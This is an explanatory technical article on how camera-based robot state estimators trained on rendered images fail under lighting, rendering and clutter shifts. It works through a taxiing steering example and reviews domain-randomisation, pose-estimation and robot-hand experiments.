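# Visual state estimators trained on rendered images, and how they fail when the deployment scene looks different

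## How a robot acts on an estimated state, and what changes between training and use

A visual state estimator is a neural network that takes camera images and estimates the state, which is the set of physical quantities a robot's controller needs, such as the position of a cup, the angle of a joint or the distance between a vehicle and the line it should follow. A control policy then turns the state into an action. The policy may be a formula written by an engineer or another trained network. Engineers often train the estimator on renders, which are images that a simulator computes from a known scene, and then use it with a real camera or in a different simulator. An estimator can be very accurate on renders like those in its training set and still send the robot off course when the light, the surfaces or the surrounding objects change.

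Some robots instead use an end-to-end policy, which maps images directly to actions without an explicit state estimate. The same changes in the images can affect this policy, but there is no estimate to inspect when something goes wrong.

### From scene to action

At any instant, the robot and its surroundings are in some physical state s. The camera produces an image o, the estimator f returns an estimate ŝ = f(o), and the policy π returns an action a = π(ŝ). The action moves the robot, which changes the next image, so an error in one estimate can affect later ones. This is called closed-loop operation.

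The image depends on more than the state. It is convenient to write

o = g(s, x)

where x stands for everything else that shapes the picture: lights, materials, camera, rendering software, other objects in view. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, split the image in the same way, with lighting and weather as their examples of x. If a policy could read the state directly, g would simply return s and x would play no role. With a camera, the estimator has to recover s whatever x happens to be.

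Rendered images are useful mainly because their labels are easy to get. Training needs pairs of images and true states, and a simulator must already have the state s to draw the image, so it can supply the label without extra measurement. Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each of five manipulation tasks and logged the true state with every frame. On a physical robot, the same label requires extra instruments or manual measurement. A simulator can also put the robot where nobody would put a real one. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, collected 10,000 simulated runway images from an aircraft placed up to 11 m from the centreline, on a runway whose edge is 10 m from the centreline.

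### Three kinds of change

The images x come from one distribution in training and another in deployment, a difference called a distribution shift. The physics may also change, or it may stay the same. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of simulation for robots by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the perception gap from the dynamics gap. The perception gap is the difference between the simulated and real images of the same state, and the dynamics gap is the difference in how the same action moves the simulated and real robots. Both are distinct from the performance gap, which is how much worse (or better) a given policy does in reality. The performance gap can be small even with an imperfect simulator, because a policy can tolerate some mismatch.

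*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple platform game in which the look of the scene can change while the motion and rewards stay fixed. For a given x, the renderer produces an image for each state, and the policy produces an action for each image. Together they form a rule from states to actions, which the paper calls the induced state policy. The paper proves that, for policies that respond only to the current image, running the image-based policy under that x yields the same behaviour, in distribution, as running the induced policy on the true state. When an estimator f feeds a controller π, the induced policy is π(f(g(s, x))). A change in lighting can therefore affect the robot as if its controller had been replaced.

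How much the replacement hurts performance depends on what changed. In KAGE-Bench, new backgrounds often made the agent fail, while changes to the agent's own appearance did comparatively little harm. Three kinds of change are worth separating.

Lighting and surfaces can differ between training and use because the sun moves, a floor is wet, or a part has a glossier finish than its model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits taxiway images into a bright and a dark set and models the estimator's errors separately for each. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025), a network that estimates the camera's own position was trained on one daytime recording of a campus and tested on another under very different illumination. Its median position error exceeded 20 m. Lighting was not the only cause, since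 the two routes overlapped only in part and the estimates were better where they did.

A change in the rendering process or the camera can alter the images even when the scene stays the same. A new simulator may compute shadows and reflections differently, and a real camera adds noise, blur, lens distortion and its own exposure control. Moving from rendered to real images always involves such a change, however carefully someone has modelled the scene.

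The remaining kind of change is in what else is in view. A distractor is an object that has no bearing on the task. A look-alike is a distractor of the same kind as the robot or object whose state the network should estimate. Look-alikes can make the correct state ambiguous, which changes in light or lens usually do not. If two identical robots are in view, one at position A and one at B, the image is the same whichever one is the intended robot, so s no longer follows from o. Even an ideal estimator would need some further rule or information to choose between them. Training on renders of a single robot never requires such a rule. If the estimator picks the wrong robot, its error is as large as the distance between the two.

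### From an estimation error to an action error

Let e = ŝ − s be the estimation error. The controller receives s + e in place of s. If the policy is smooth and e is small, the resulting change in the action is

π(s + e) − π(s) ≈ J e

where J is the matrix of the policy's sensitivities: each entry gives the change in one component of the action per unit change in one component of the state. The squared size of the action error is then eᵀJᵀJe. Shcherba and colleagues use this expression to compare two ways of training an estimator, on its state errors or on the action errors that follow from them. The matrix JᵀJ acts as a set of weights. An error in a direction to which the policy is insensitive costs almost nothing, and an equally large error in another direction can change the action completely.

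For a learned policy, J varies from state to state, so an error that is harmless at one moment may be harmful at the next. The formula is also accurate only for small errors. When a look-alike throws the estimate off by a metre, a first-order expansion may be of little use, and the only safe course is to compute π(ŝ) directly.

The ordinary training loss does not account for this, because it typically penalises errors in each component equally, after some scaling. The choice of loss can substantially affect performance even without any visual shift. On one tray-balancing task, adding the action error to the training loss raised Shcherba's success rate (the share of trials that met the task criterion) from 28.9% to 64.1%.

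### A vehicle that follows a line

A small published example allows all of this to be worked out by hand. It comes from a benchmark in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing-mounted camera, and Katz and colleagues give the steering law as

steering = −0.74p − 0.44h

where p is the sideways distance from the centreline and h is the heading error, the angle between the vehicle's direction and the line. The units are metres and degrees, as in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), and the steering angle is in degrees too. The vehicle travels at v = 5 m/s with a wheelbase of L = 5 m. It drifts sideways at v sin h metres per second, and its heading turns at a rate of (v/L) tan(steering). Here J is just the pair (−0.74, −0.44), and because the law is linear the first-order formula is exact.

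Suppose the estimates are off by a constant 1 m and 2 degrees, both in the positive direction. The steering error is −0.74 × 1 − 0.44 × 2 = −1.62 degrees. The vehicle turns until it reaches a point where it neither drifts nor turns, which requires h = 0 and zero steering:

−0.74(p + 1) − 0.44(0 + 2) = 0, so p = −1.62/0.74 ≈ −2.2 m.

The aircraft settles about 2.2 m from the line, more than twice the position error, because the heading error adds another 1.2 m. Feedback does not remove the offset because the controller balances the estimated values and has no access to the true ones. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the line.

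If the heading error has the opposite sign, the estimates are off by 1 m and −2 degrees. The state error is the same size as before, but the steering error is only −0.74 + 0.88 = 0.14 degrees, and the vehicle settles 0.19 m from the line. eᵀJᵀJe differs between the two cases by a factor of more than 130.

Constant errors are fairly harmless because the vehicle still settles somewhere. Errors that depend on the state are worse. Suppose that in an unfamiliar scene the network returns kp instead of p, with k below 1, but still estimates the heading correctly. The steering law then uses kp in place of p. The table shows what happens to a vehicle that starts parallel to the line, calculated from the equations above with steering updated once a second, as in the benchmark.

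| Estimate of p | Steering law in effect | What happens to an offset |
|---|---|---|
| p | −0.74p − 0.44h | halves in about 6 s |
| 0.5p | −0.37p − 0.44h | halves in about 10 s |
| 0.1p | −0.074p − 0.44h | halves in about 47 s |
| 0 | −0.44h | never shrinks |
| −p | +0.74p − 0.44h | grows from 1 m to 10 m in about 21 s |

At k = 0.1, the vehicle travels more than 200 m before halving its offset. At k = 0, it straightens out and stays parallel to the centreline indefinitely. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) started its simulated runs with an offset of 5 m and a heading error of 10 degrees. From that start, a vehicle whose position estimate was stuck at zero would straighten out about 6.5 m from the centreline.

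Shrinkage also magnifies the effect of any constant error. If the network returns kp + 1 for the position and h + 2 for the heading, the resting point moves from 2.2 m to 2.2/k m. That is 4.4 m when k = 0.5 and 10.9 m when k = 0.2, which is past the edge of the runway.

When the sign of the position estimate is wrong, each correction pushes the vehicle further out. This can happen even if the sign isn't wrong everywhere, because the effect depends on the slope of the estimate against the true position p. In any range where the estimate falls as p rises and the heading estimate is still correct, the vehicle moves away from the point where it would otherwise have settled.

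*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to expect shrinkage in particular. In tests across eight datasets, network outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best single answer for a network that had to ignore its input. The paper's explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, until the fixed terms that the network adds regardless of input dominate the result. For a network trained on squared error, the best constant is the average label. If the training offsets lie evenly on both sides of the centreline, their average is zero, so the estimator would tend to estimate that the vehicle is on the centreline when the image is least like the training images.

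This extrapolates from their result, since none of the eight datasets involved a robot and only two had continuous labels. They also found exceptions, including images altered to mislead the network, and do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. Still, their result makes shrinkage a more natural first guess than random error.

### Why a low average error is weak evidence

Researchers usually report an estimator's average error on held-out renders, which are images the simulator generated in the same way as the training set but that were not used in training. This is an open-loop error because the images are fixed in advance and the estimates don't affect which image comes next. A closed-loop failure is a failure of the task, such as leaving the runway, while the robot is using the estimates to steer.

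The most obvious limitation of held-out renders is that they draw x from the training distribution, so their average error covers only familiar lights, familiar materials and a familiar renderer. The factor k could fall from 1 on every held-out render to 0.1 on the first overcast day without changing that average.

Even with x unchanged, an average error discards information that the control loop depends on. Two estimators that are each off by exactly 1 m on every image have the same mean absolute error, but their effects on the vehicle can differ. If one always errs to the same side, the vehicle settles 1 m from the line. If the other switches sides every second, the steering corrections nearly cancel, and the vehicle moves by only about a centimetre.

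The choice of test states can hide the fact that an estimator is useless. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, ran 400 simulations of an aircraft steered from images, under a different steering law, and found an average offset of 0.287 m after 20 seconds. On images taken at those moments, an estimator that always returned zero would have a mean position error of only 0.287 m, even though it could not correct any offset. On a test set spread evenly from −11 to 11 m, like the one Katz and colleagues collected, its mean error would be 5.5 m. A reported average is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which states it covers. But a better spread of states does not address unfamiliar values of x.

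The estimator's errors also affect which images it receives next. An early error moves the vehicle to a new position, where the estimator may be less accurate, and the next error moves it from there. Julian and colleagues point out that proving small pixel changes cannot move the output much for a given image does not settle whether a sequence of such changes can take the aircraft off the taxiway. Restricting the outputs to plausible values is not enough either. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the runway system can reach an error state even when each estimate lies within the safe range.

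Open-loop error is still useful, because large errors on held-out renders are a good reason to stop. Most of the problems above would disappear if the error stayed small in every state and under every x the robot could meet, but a small average error is a much weaker condition.

### The common remedies

Two remedies are meant to make the estimator depend less on x before deployment. Domain randomisation varies the simulated scene at random while the training images are rendered, which makes the training distribution of x much wider. For one of their tasks, Shcherba and colleagues randomised the background, the reflectance of materials, the colours of a cube's frame, and the position, strength and colour temperature of two lights.

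Data augmentation means altering the finished images, for instance by shifting their colours, cropping them or pasting in other objects, while keeping or adjusting the labels. It takes less work than rendering new images, and it also works on real photographs. It can easily darken a whole picture, but because it has only the pixels to work with, adding a second robot that casts a correct shadow on the first requires the renderer or a good imitation of one.

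Randomisation and augmentation both depend on someone choosing what to vary. If the random scenes never contain a second robot, the estimator gets no practice with one, however many lamps and textures the simulator uses. Domain adaptation avoids some of this guesswork by adjusting the trained network with images from the place where it will work, but those images have to be collected. Zero-shot transfer means using the estimator in a new setting without training it on any data from that setting, and it is the harder test of whether randomisation or augmentation has covered enough.

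## An object localiser trained only on randomised renders

Much of the later work on domain randomisation builds on an estimator that locates one object on a table from a single webcam picture. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained it on crude renders of the task and tested it on photographs. A robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Researchers have since spent nearly a decade working out which parts of the method matter, and their answers don't entirely agree.

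### The 2017 experiment

The network was a modified VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network. It took one 224 × 224 pixel image and returned the x, y and z coordinates of the object's centre. Tobin's group trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, including a cone, a cube and a tetrahedron. Training minimised the squared distance between estimated and true positions. The group used a smaller training step than usual, partly because the network otherwise tended to get stuck placing every object at the centre of the table. Kang and colleagues saw networks drift towards this kind of constant answer on unfamiliar inputs.

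Domain randomisation begins with a list of things to vary and a range for each. Here the list covered the number and shape of the distractors (up to ten), the position and texture of everything on the table, and the textures of the table, floor, robot and backdrop. It also covered the number of lights, their positions, directions and highlights, and the noise in the image. The camera could sit anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around a hand-placed starting point, turn by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and change its field of view by up to 5%. For every training image, a program draws a random value for each item on the list, builds the scene, renders it and takes the object's coordinates from the simulator as the label. The localiser then trains on thousands of these image-label pairs as it would on labelled photographs.

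None of the training scenes looked realistic. Each texture was a flat random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard, and the renderer was the basic one built into the physics simulator MuJoCo. The same cone could be green in one image and have pink checks in the next, so the network couldn't identify it by colour and had to use shape and size.

The group tested the network on 480 webcam photographs, 60 per shape, and measured the true positions by lining each object up with a grid on the table. In 20 of the 60 the object stood alone, in 20 it had distractors around it, and in 20 another object also hid part of it. Averaged over the eight shapes, the errors were about 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 cm respectively. The worst result was for the partly hidden tetrahedron, at 3.2 cm with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, which suggests a few very large misses among many good estimates. Errors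 were lower on the simulated training images, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm. These figures come from the best network in a small search over training settings, so they may be slightly optimistic.

The grasping trials used two of the most accurate detectors, each in 20 increasingly cluttered scenes. An off-the-shelf motion planner computed the arm's movement from the estimated position. In a further test with a can of Spam, surrounded by groceries absent from training, the robot succeeded 9 times out of 10. The 40 trials with two good detectors leave the failure rate quite uncertain (anything from about 1% to 17% would fit). The task was also forgiving in that the robot acted on a single estimate per grasp, so errors could not build up through a closed loop.

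Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the recipe one at a time, training each version on 20,000 images. The errors on real photographs, in centimetres, were:

| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera fixed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

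With 10,000 training images, accuracy also fell considerably when there were fewer than 1,000 different textures, but with 1,000 textures, 1,000 images did about as well as 10,000. More images helped up to around 50,000. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs needed far fewer images, but a network starting from random weights was nearly as good when given enough renders.

### Why random scenes should help

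In the notation of the previous section, training minimises the average of |f(g(s, x)) − s|² over random states s and random values of everything else, x. If the colour of the table varies independently of the cone's position, it carries no information about that position, and a network that relies on it has a higher loss. The cone's outline remains informative because it depends on the cone's position in every render. The argument is that, if the variation is wide enough, the network will process a photograph as one more variation.

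Ren, Luo and colleagues (2019) describe the assumptions behind this approach in *Domain Randomization for Active Pose Estimation*. The network must be able to extract, from every training image, some set of features that is enough to determine the pose. The same features must also be present in real images and be enough to determine the pose there. Training can enforce only the first condition. They argue that the second is plausible for a rigid object with an accurate 3D model, since relative sizes and shapes are the same in the render and in the photograph.

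The argument does not cover factors that nobody thought to vary. A feature that depends on such a factor is reliable in every training image, so relying on it does not raise the training loss. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the target was always alone during training, so a rule that finds the only object on the tabletop works as well in training as one that finds the cone. The error rose to more than 7 cm on a real tabletop with other objects on it.

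The experiment also kept the simulated table at a constant height, this time deliberately, because a single camera gives a line of sight to an object but only weak evidence of its distance. With the height fixed, the object had to lie where that line met the table. If the real table were 2 cm lower and the camera looked down at 45 degrees, an estimator that relied on the simulated height would misplace every object by about 2.8 cm, roughly twice its normal error. The 2017 tests did not include such a table. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a study of large robot policies, includes table height among the five factors it randomises.

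Some omissions from the simulation are harmless. The detectors still worked when the real floor had cables and tape on it, although the simulated floor had been clear. Much of the difficulty with the method is predicting which omissions will matter.

### What averaging reveals about the remaining error

An error of a centimetre is too large for tight assembly. Ren's group reduced it without changing how they trained the network, which estimated the position of a peg relative to a green cylinder. They moved the cylinder to each of the four corners of the table, took an image each time, corrected each estimate for the known movement and averaged the four. The error fell from 1.57 to 0.62 cm in one direction and from 1.10 to 0.46 cm in the other.

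Averaging four independent errors of equal size would reduce the error by a factor of two, and here it fell by a factor of about 2.4. Two images with the cylinder at opposite corners did almost as well as four, with errors of 0.64 cm in one direction and 0.46 cm in the other. Two images with it at corners on the same edge gave errors of 1.17 and 0.47 cm. Ren and colleagues attribute the better result from opposite corners to the greater difference between the views.

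A more specific possible explanation is that the network tends to underestimate the distance between peg and cylinder. This would shift every estimate towards the cylinder, so the errors from opposite corners would cancel. Errors from two corners on the same edge would cancel only along that edge. The paper did not test this, but it would be the same kind of shrinkage that sent the taxiing aircraft off its line in the previous section. Known movements don't always help this much. With a smaller peg and a camera that moved between three viewpoints, the larger of the two position errors fell only from 1.97 to 1.50 cm.

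### Render quality, textures and clutter

*Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2021) directly tested whether rendering quality is as unimportant as the 2017 result could suggest. It used a network of the same design, extended to estimate orientation as well as position. Alghonaim and Johns rendered 30,000 images of each of four simple shapes at eight levels of quality and tested on 100 real photographs per shape. The object's colour and background were known in advance, and there were no distractors.

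From the crudest rendering level to the best, the error across the image fell from 4.37 to 0.53 cm and the orientation error from 13 to about 3 degrees. The crudest images had no directional lights, so there was little shading to reveal an object's shape. Adding these lights brought most of the gain, cutting the error across the image to 1.44 cm. Crude shadows lowered it only to 1.40 cm. A more advanced renderer and better shadows, introduced together, lowered it to 0.83 cm, but the comparison can't separate their effects. Smoother edges, finer shadows and a little deliberate noise accounted for the rest.

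Estimating distance from the camera was still difficult. Even at the best quality, the error in distance was 2.38 cm, more than four times the error across the image. Tobin's task had mostly avoided this difficulty because the table was fixed.

Good images take longer to render, at 27.2 milliseconds each against 8.4 for the crudest, so five minutes produces about 11,000 good images or 36,000 crude ones. With rendering time held constant, using good images for a quarter of the set cut the error sharply, but there was no clear trend beyond that. The abstract claims that a few good images beat many poor ones. This is true when all-good sets are compared with all-crude ones, but the curves equally support the weaker recommendation to include some good images.

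Alghonaim and Johns's second experiment resembled real use more closely. The test photographs could have any background and contained cups, books, candles and other objects absent from training. They compared five kinds of training image, all rendered at high quality, with between 128 and 32,768 images of each kind. For estimating position, random distractors helped more than random textures, and the combination was best throughout. Photographs pasted behind the object and plain coloured backgrounds gave some of the worst results. Objects that stand beside the target and cast shadows were evidently more useful than real pixels in the background.

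The best network still failed in very cluttered scenes, in dark scenes, and when a distractor had the same colour as the target. The 2017 detectors, by contrast, could find objects close to others of the same colour. The choice of training colours may explain the difference. The 2017 targets had random colours, whereas Alghonaim and Johns kept the target within 10% of its estimated real colour. Colour was therefore a useful clue in their training images, and the network could learn to rely on it.

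The localiser failed in dark scenes even though the training range for light intensity went down to zero. Dark scenes were rare in training. A uniform draw between 0 and 2,000 lux falls below 100 lux only one time in twenty, and a scene with two or three lights is dark only if all of them are dim.

### Choosing the ranges

Testing each choice of randomisation ranges on a robot is slow. Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023), in *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, used a faster test. They took 250 photographs of three coloured cubes on their robot's table, trained a network on renders to locate the cubes relative to the gripper, and adjusted the randomisation one factor at a time to reduce the network's error on the photographs. They then used these settings to train end-to-end policies for seven tasks, such as stacking, sweeping and straightening a rope.

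The table gives the cube error in centimetres for the normal scene and for scenes with a new tablecloth, different lighting, other cube colours or a shifted camera. Each training set had 20,000 renders unless stated otherwise.

| Training | Normal scene | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain renders | 7.55 | 8.22 |
| Image augmentation only | 6.92 | 7.17 |
| Random textures only | 2.52 | 3.53 |
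| Textures and lighting | 2.66 | 3.65 |
| Textures, lighting and object colours | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| The same with camera variation | 1.33 | 2.70 |
| The same with image augmentation | 0.95 | 1.97 |
| The same with 100,000 renders | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| 750 real images, no renders | 0.72 | 3.08 |

Data augmentation was a poor replacement for domain randomisation. When the training renders were varied only by shifting their brightness, colour and position after rendering, the localisation error was larger than the 5 cm cubes. On the robot, policies trained with augmentation alone failed all 140 trials. Adding augmentation to full randomisation did help, cutting the cube error by more than a quarter.

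The cube error got worse when the range of random colours was too wide or too narrow. If the range is wide enough for a red cube to be rendered yellow, the cubes can no longer be told apart in the image, and the estimate with the lowest expected error may lie somewhere between them. Small variations in the camera helped, but large ones made the results worse. Realistic textures from a library of 1,203 materials did much better than the random colours and patterns of the 2017 recipe, but they were also more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

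The settings ranked in the same order on the robot. Adding random textures to the augmentation raised the average from 0 to 11.3 successes in 20 trials. Adding variation in lighting and object colours raised it to 14.0, and adding camera variation raised it to 18.6, although the seven task results listed beside that last figure average 17.9. Average open-loop error therefore predicted closed-loop success, which the steering example gave little reason to expect. This was probably helped by the photographs coming from the robot's own table, and by the comparison involving only four settings that differed widely in quality. Using those photographs also means that the method isn't completely free of real data, even though every training image was a render.

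On the stacking task, Garcia and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on 150 real demonstrations, collected in about four and a half hours. Both succeeded every time in the normal scene. With a patterned tablecloth, the policy trained on renders succeeded 20 times out of 20, and the one trained on real images succeeded once. Training on real images from one table has the same weakness as training on renders that never vary. Both policies often failed when the camera was shifted, with 11 and 8 successes respectively, although the renders had included camera variation.

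Most randomisation ranges are still chosen by judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 920 lighting environments and 957 textures in training, but reports that the ranges were not tuned extensively and leaves a systematic choice to future work. Some groups let a program widen the ranges during training, a method best known from work on robot hands.

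### How much does lighting matter?

In the cube test, adding random lights to random textures made little difference, changing the error from 2.52 to 2.66 cm. It didn't help in the changed scenes either, even though some of them had dim or coloured light. Two other studies, however, found that lighting was the most important factor they varied.

In *Photo-realistic Neural Domain Randomization*, Zakharov, Ambruș and colleagues (2022) used two sets of photographs of the same objects in the same surroundings under very different light. An estimator trained on real photographs from the first set scored 90.9 on other images from that set and 22.2 on the second set (higher is better). Little else changed between the sets, so the comparison isolates the effect of lighting unusually well.

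Their remedy was a neural network that imitates a ray tracer, which computes an image by following the paths of light. The network takes about 2.5 milliseconds per image instead of the ray tracer's 4 seconds, so every training step can use new materials and a new light position. An estimator trained this way scored 88.2 under the original lighting and 40.4 under the new lighting. One trained on 4,352 images from the ordinary ray tracer scored 86.6 and 37.4. Random lighting had nearly doubled the score under new lighting compared with training on real images, but the score still fell by more than half when the light changed.

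Zakharov and colleagues also trained with the light fixed in one place. This gave a score of 73.0 under the original lighting, and moving the light around raised it by about 21%. Simulating light that bounces between surfaces, which takes a lot of computation and makes renders look much more natural, added only about 1%. They didn't repeat this comparison under the new lighting, where it would have been most informative.

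*VLK* (2026) trains humanoid robots on renders of reconstructed rooms. In a simulator with perturbed lighting and camera settings, robots trained without randomisation completed a walking task in 41% of trials. Randomising the camera settings in training raised this to 48%, randomising the lighting to 87%, and randomising both to 90%.

These experiments differ in too many ways for one explanation to be certain, but the measured benefit of lighting randomisation probably depends on what else was randomised and on how the test scenes differed from the training scenes. Garcia's group added random lighting after they had already randomised the textures. Random textures also change the brightness and colour of most surfaces, so random lighting may have added little. The group also varied the light's position and strength but apparently not its colour, while one of their test scenes used coloured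 lamps. The walking result is partly due to the test, which changed the same two factors that the training had varied.

### Wide variation or realistic rendering

The 2017 recipe used varied renders rather than realistic ones. The alternative is to make renders realistic enough that they differ little from real images. Most of the evidence suggests that variation matters more and that realism adds to its benefit, although researchers treated the two as opposing strategies for some time.

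*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) tested both strategies on one task. Policies trained with plain grey objects succeeded in 5 to 20% of attempts in unfamiliar scenes, depending on the subtask. Training with random flat colours and lighting, much as in 2017, raised this to between 65.8 and 70%. A full library of realistic materials with the same random lighting raised it to between 81 and 86%. Most of the improvement therefore came from random flat colours and lighting, and realistic materials added 11 to 20 points. As with Garcia's textures, some of the extra gain may come from variety, since the materials differ in gloss and pattern as well as colour.

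Realistic scenes still need variation. *GS-Playground* (2026) builds its simulator from scans of real places. These look convincing, but the lighting of the original recording is fixed into them, so *GS-Playground* also randomises brightness, contrast and exposure.

How the variation is constructed also seems to matter. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) tested separate design choices on three sets of industrial parts. The task was object detection, in which the network draws a box around each part but does not estimate its full pose. Random materials, coloured lights, exponential sampling of light intensity and letting objects fall into place under simulated gravity consistently helped. Together, these choices could affect the results more than the number of images did. Exponential sampling produces more dimly lit training images than uniform sampling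 does, which is relevant to the dark scenes where the 2021 estimator failed.

The strongest challenge to simulator randomisation comes from methods that use a generative video model to repaint the renders. *RoboRender* (2026) argues that ordinary randomised frames are visually incoherent and fail to capture how real materials and light behave. *DemoFoundry* (2026) reports that a large policy trained on repainted images moved a can to a tray in 18 of 30 real trials under altered lighting, against 2 of 30 for the same policy trained with randomised simulator images, which also included altered lighting. If the comparison holds up, randomising a factor is not enough when the simulated version looks too little like the real one. But *DemoFoundry* configured the baseline by hand, and a baseline with better-chosen lights might have done much better.

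### Estimates without a usable measure of confidence

All the experiments so far measure how often or how closely an estimator is right, but factory operators also need to know when it is wrong. *Industrial Application of 6D Pose Estimation for Robotic Manipulation* (Quentin, Knoll and Goehring, 2023) examines this at BMW, using a robot that picks parts from a container and places them in order for the assembly line. It tests a difficult part, a shiny antenna cover without distinctive markings, and an easier one, an interior door handle.

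The comparison covered two estimators, DenseFusion and GDR-Net. DenseFusion uses a colour image and a depth image, which records the distance to each point, while GDR-Net uses colour alone. Each was trained on 80,000 real images, on 50,000 randomised renders, or on both. The renders followed the standard method, with random materials, lights and backgrounds and up to ten distractor objects. In the robot trials, each version had to move 40 parts of each kind.

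When the estimators were trained on real images, at least 97.5% of the robot's attempts succeeded with either estimator on either part. When they were trained only on renders, success varied widely with the part and the estimator. DenseFusion reached 97.5% on the handles but 60.8% on the antenna covers, whose reflective surfaces produced false depth readings. GDR-Net, which doesn't use depth images, reached 87.1% on the covers. It failed every time on the handles because it estimated their position as too high, so the gripper closed on air. This result may overstate GDR-Net's weakness, since Quentin and colleagues had switched off its built-in data augmentation to keep the comparison equal.

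Even a 97.5% success rate is low for an assembly line. At the 20 seconds per part that the trials allowed, four or five picks an hour would fail, and any failure could damage a part or stop the robot. Most estimates had errors below the 1.5 cm that a typical gripper tolerates, but on the test photographs even the best network was occasionally off by as much as 4 cm.

A robot can tolerate occasional bad estimates if it can recognise them, because it can take another picture and try again. DenseFusion returns a confidence between 0 and 1 with each pose. If this confidence were reliable, accepting only high-confidence poses would remove the errors, along with some good estimates. In the tests, raising the confidence threshold mostly left the share of correct poses unchanged and sometimes lowered it. This problem was most evident in the networks trained on renders. GDR-Net provides no confidence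 value, and neither does the 2017 localiser, which returns three coordinates whether or not the scene is familiar.

Quentin's group concluded that the main obstacle to industrial use was unreliable confidence values rather than insufficient accuracy. This fits the occasional large errors of the better networks, but it fits GDR-Net's errors on the handles less well, because those were systematic. With reliable confidence values, the robot could have avoided the failed grasps, but it still would not have delivered any handles.

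## Robot hands and arms whose controllers were trained on the true state

The localisers in the previous section mostly had to be right once per grasp. A hand that turns an object between its fingers needs a new estimate about twelve times a second, and a bad estimate can make it drop the object. Engineers often train two parts separately for such a robot. A control policy learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, using the object's exact position and orientation from the simulator. A visual estimator learns to recover that position and orientation from rendered images. On the real robot, the unchanged policy uses the estimator's output in place of the exact state.

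The first three hand systems described date from 2018, 2019 and 2022, so they don't show what robot hands can do now. OpenAI's two are still informative because the company ran the same kind of policy on both measured and estimated states, so the results give some idea of how much worse the policy performs with estimates.

### OpenAI's block rotation, 2018

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues used a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block with coloured faces. Each time the hand brought the block within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation, it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

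The policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, or roughly 40 billion control steps, to learn this under randomised physics. The estimator needed only about 26 million sets of three images, rendered from one million states that the group logged while running the policy in simulation. The main attraction of training the two parts separately is that the simulator doesn't have to render every step of the policy's training, as it would if the policy learned from images.

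The estimator used three colour cameras, placed about 50 cm from the hand, because a single view can leave the block's pose ambiguous. The same layers processed all three images, and further layers combined the results into one position and one orientation. The cameras replaced sensors only for the block, and a separate motion capture system with 16 cameras still tracked light-emitting markers on the fingertips.

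For each render, the program placed four to six lights at random in the upper half-sphere, with a total intensity as low as zero. It gave the robot a random colour, varied how glossy and metallic the surfaces looked, changed the contrast by up to half and added noise. It also moved the cameras by up to 1.5 mm and turned them by up to 3 degrees. It kept the block's hue within 1% of the measured value, presumably because the colours distinguish the block's faces. The group also simplified the real scene by using a white background and cleaning off debris with a sticky cloth between trials.

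The group measured the estimator's average error on renders from Unity (the training renderer), renders from MuJoCo (not used in training) and 992 sets of real photographs.

| Test images | Orientation error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Unity renders | 2.71° | 3.12 mm |
| MuJoCo renders | 3.23° | 3.71 mm |
| Real photographs | 5.01° | 9.27 mm |

Some of the real-world error comes from the labels, because the markers were imperfectly placed and their readings arrived late. The next table gives the mean number of consecutive targets reached, with the median in brackets.

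| Source of the block's pose | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state or motion capture | 43.4 (50) | 18.8 (13) |
| Vision | 30.0 (33) | 15.2 (11.5) |

The simulated trials with vision used MuJoCo images, so they already included a change of renderer. The average errors on those images were small, yet the hand reached 13 fewer targets per trial. Some of that loss might also have occurred with Unity images, but the group did not test those in closed loop.

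Andrychowicz and colleagues called the difference between motion capture and vision on the real hand surprisingly small, but it is also very uncertain. The averages differ by 3.6 targets, with a standard error of about 7, because each comes from ten trials that varied widely. The group also ran the two sets of trials at different times, and when OpenAI retested the same 2018 policy a year later on modified hardware, its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Even with accurate poses, the real hand usually failed well before 50 targets, which left less room for a poor estimate to reduce performance.

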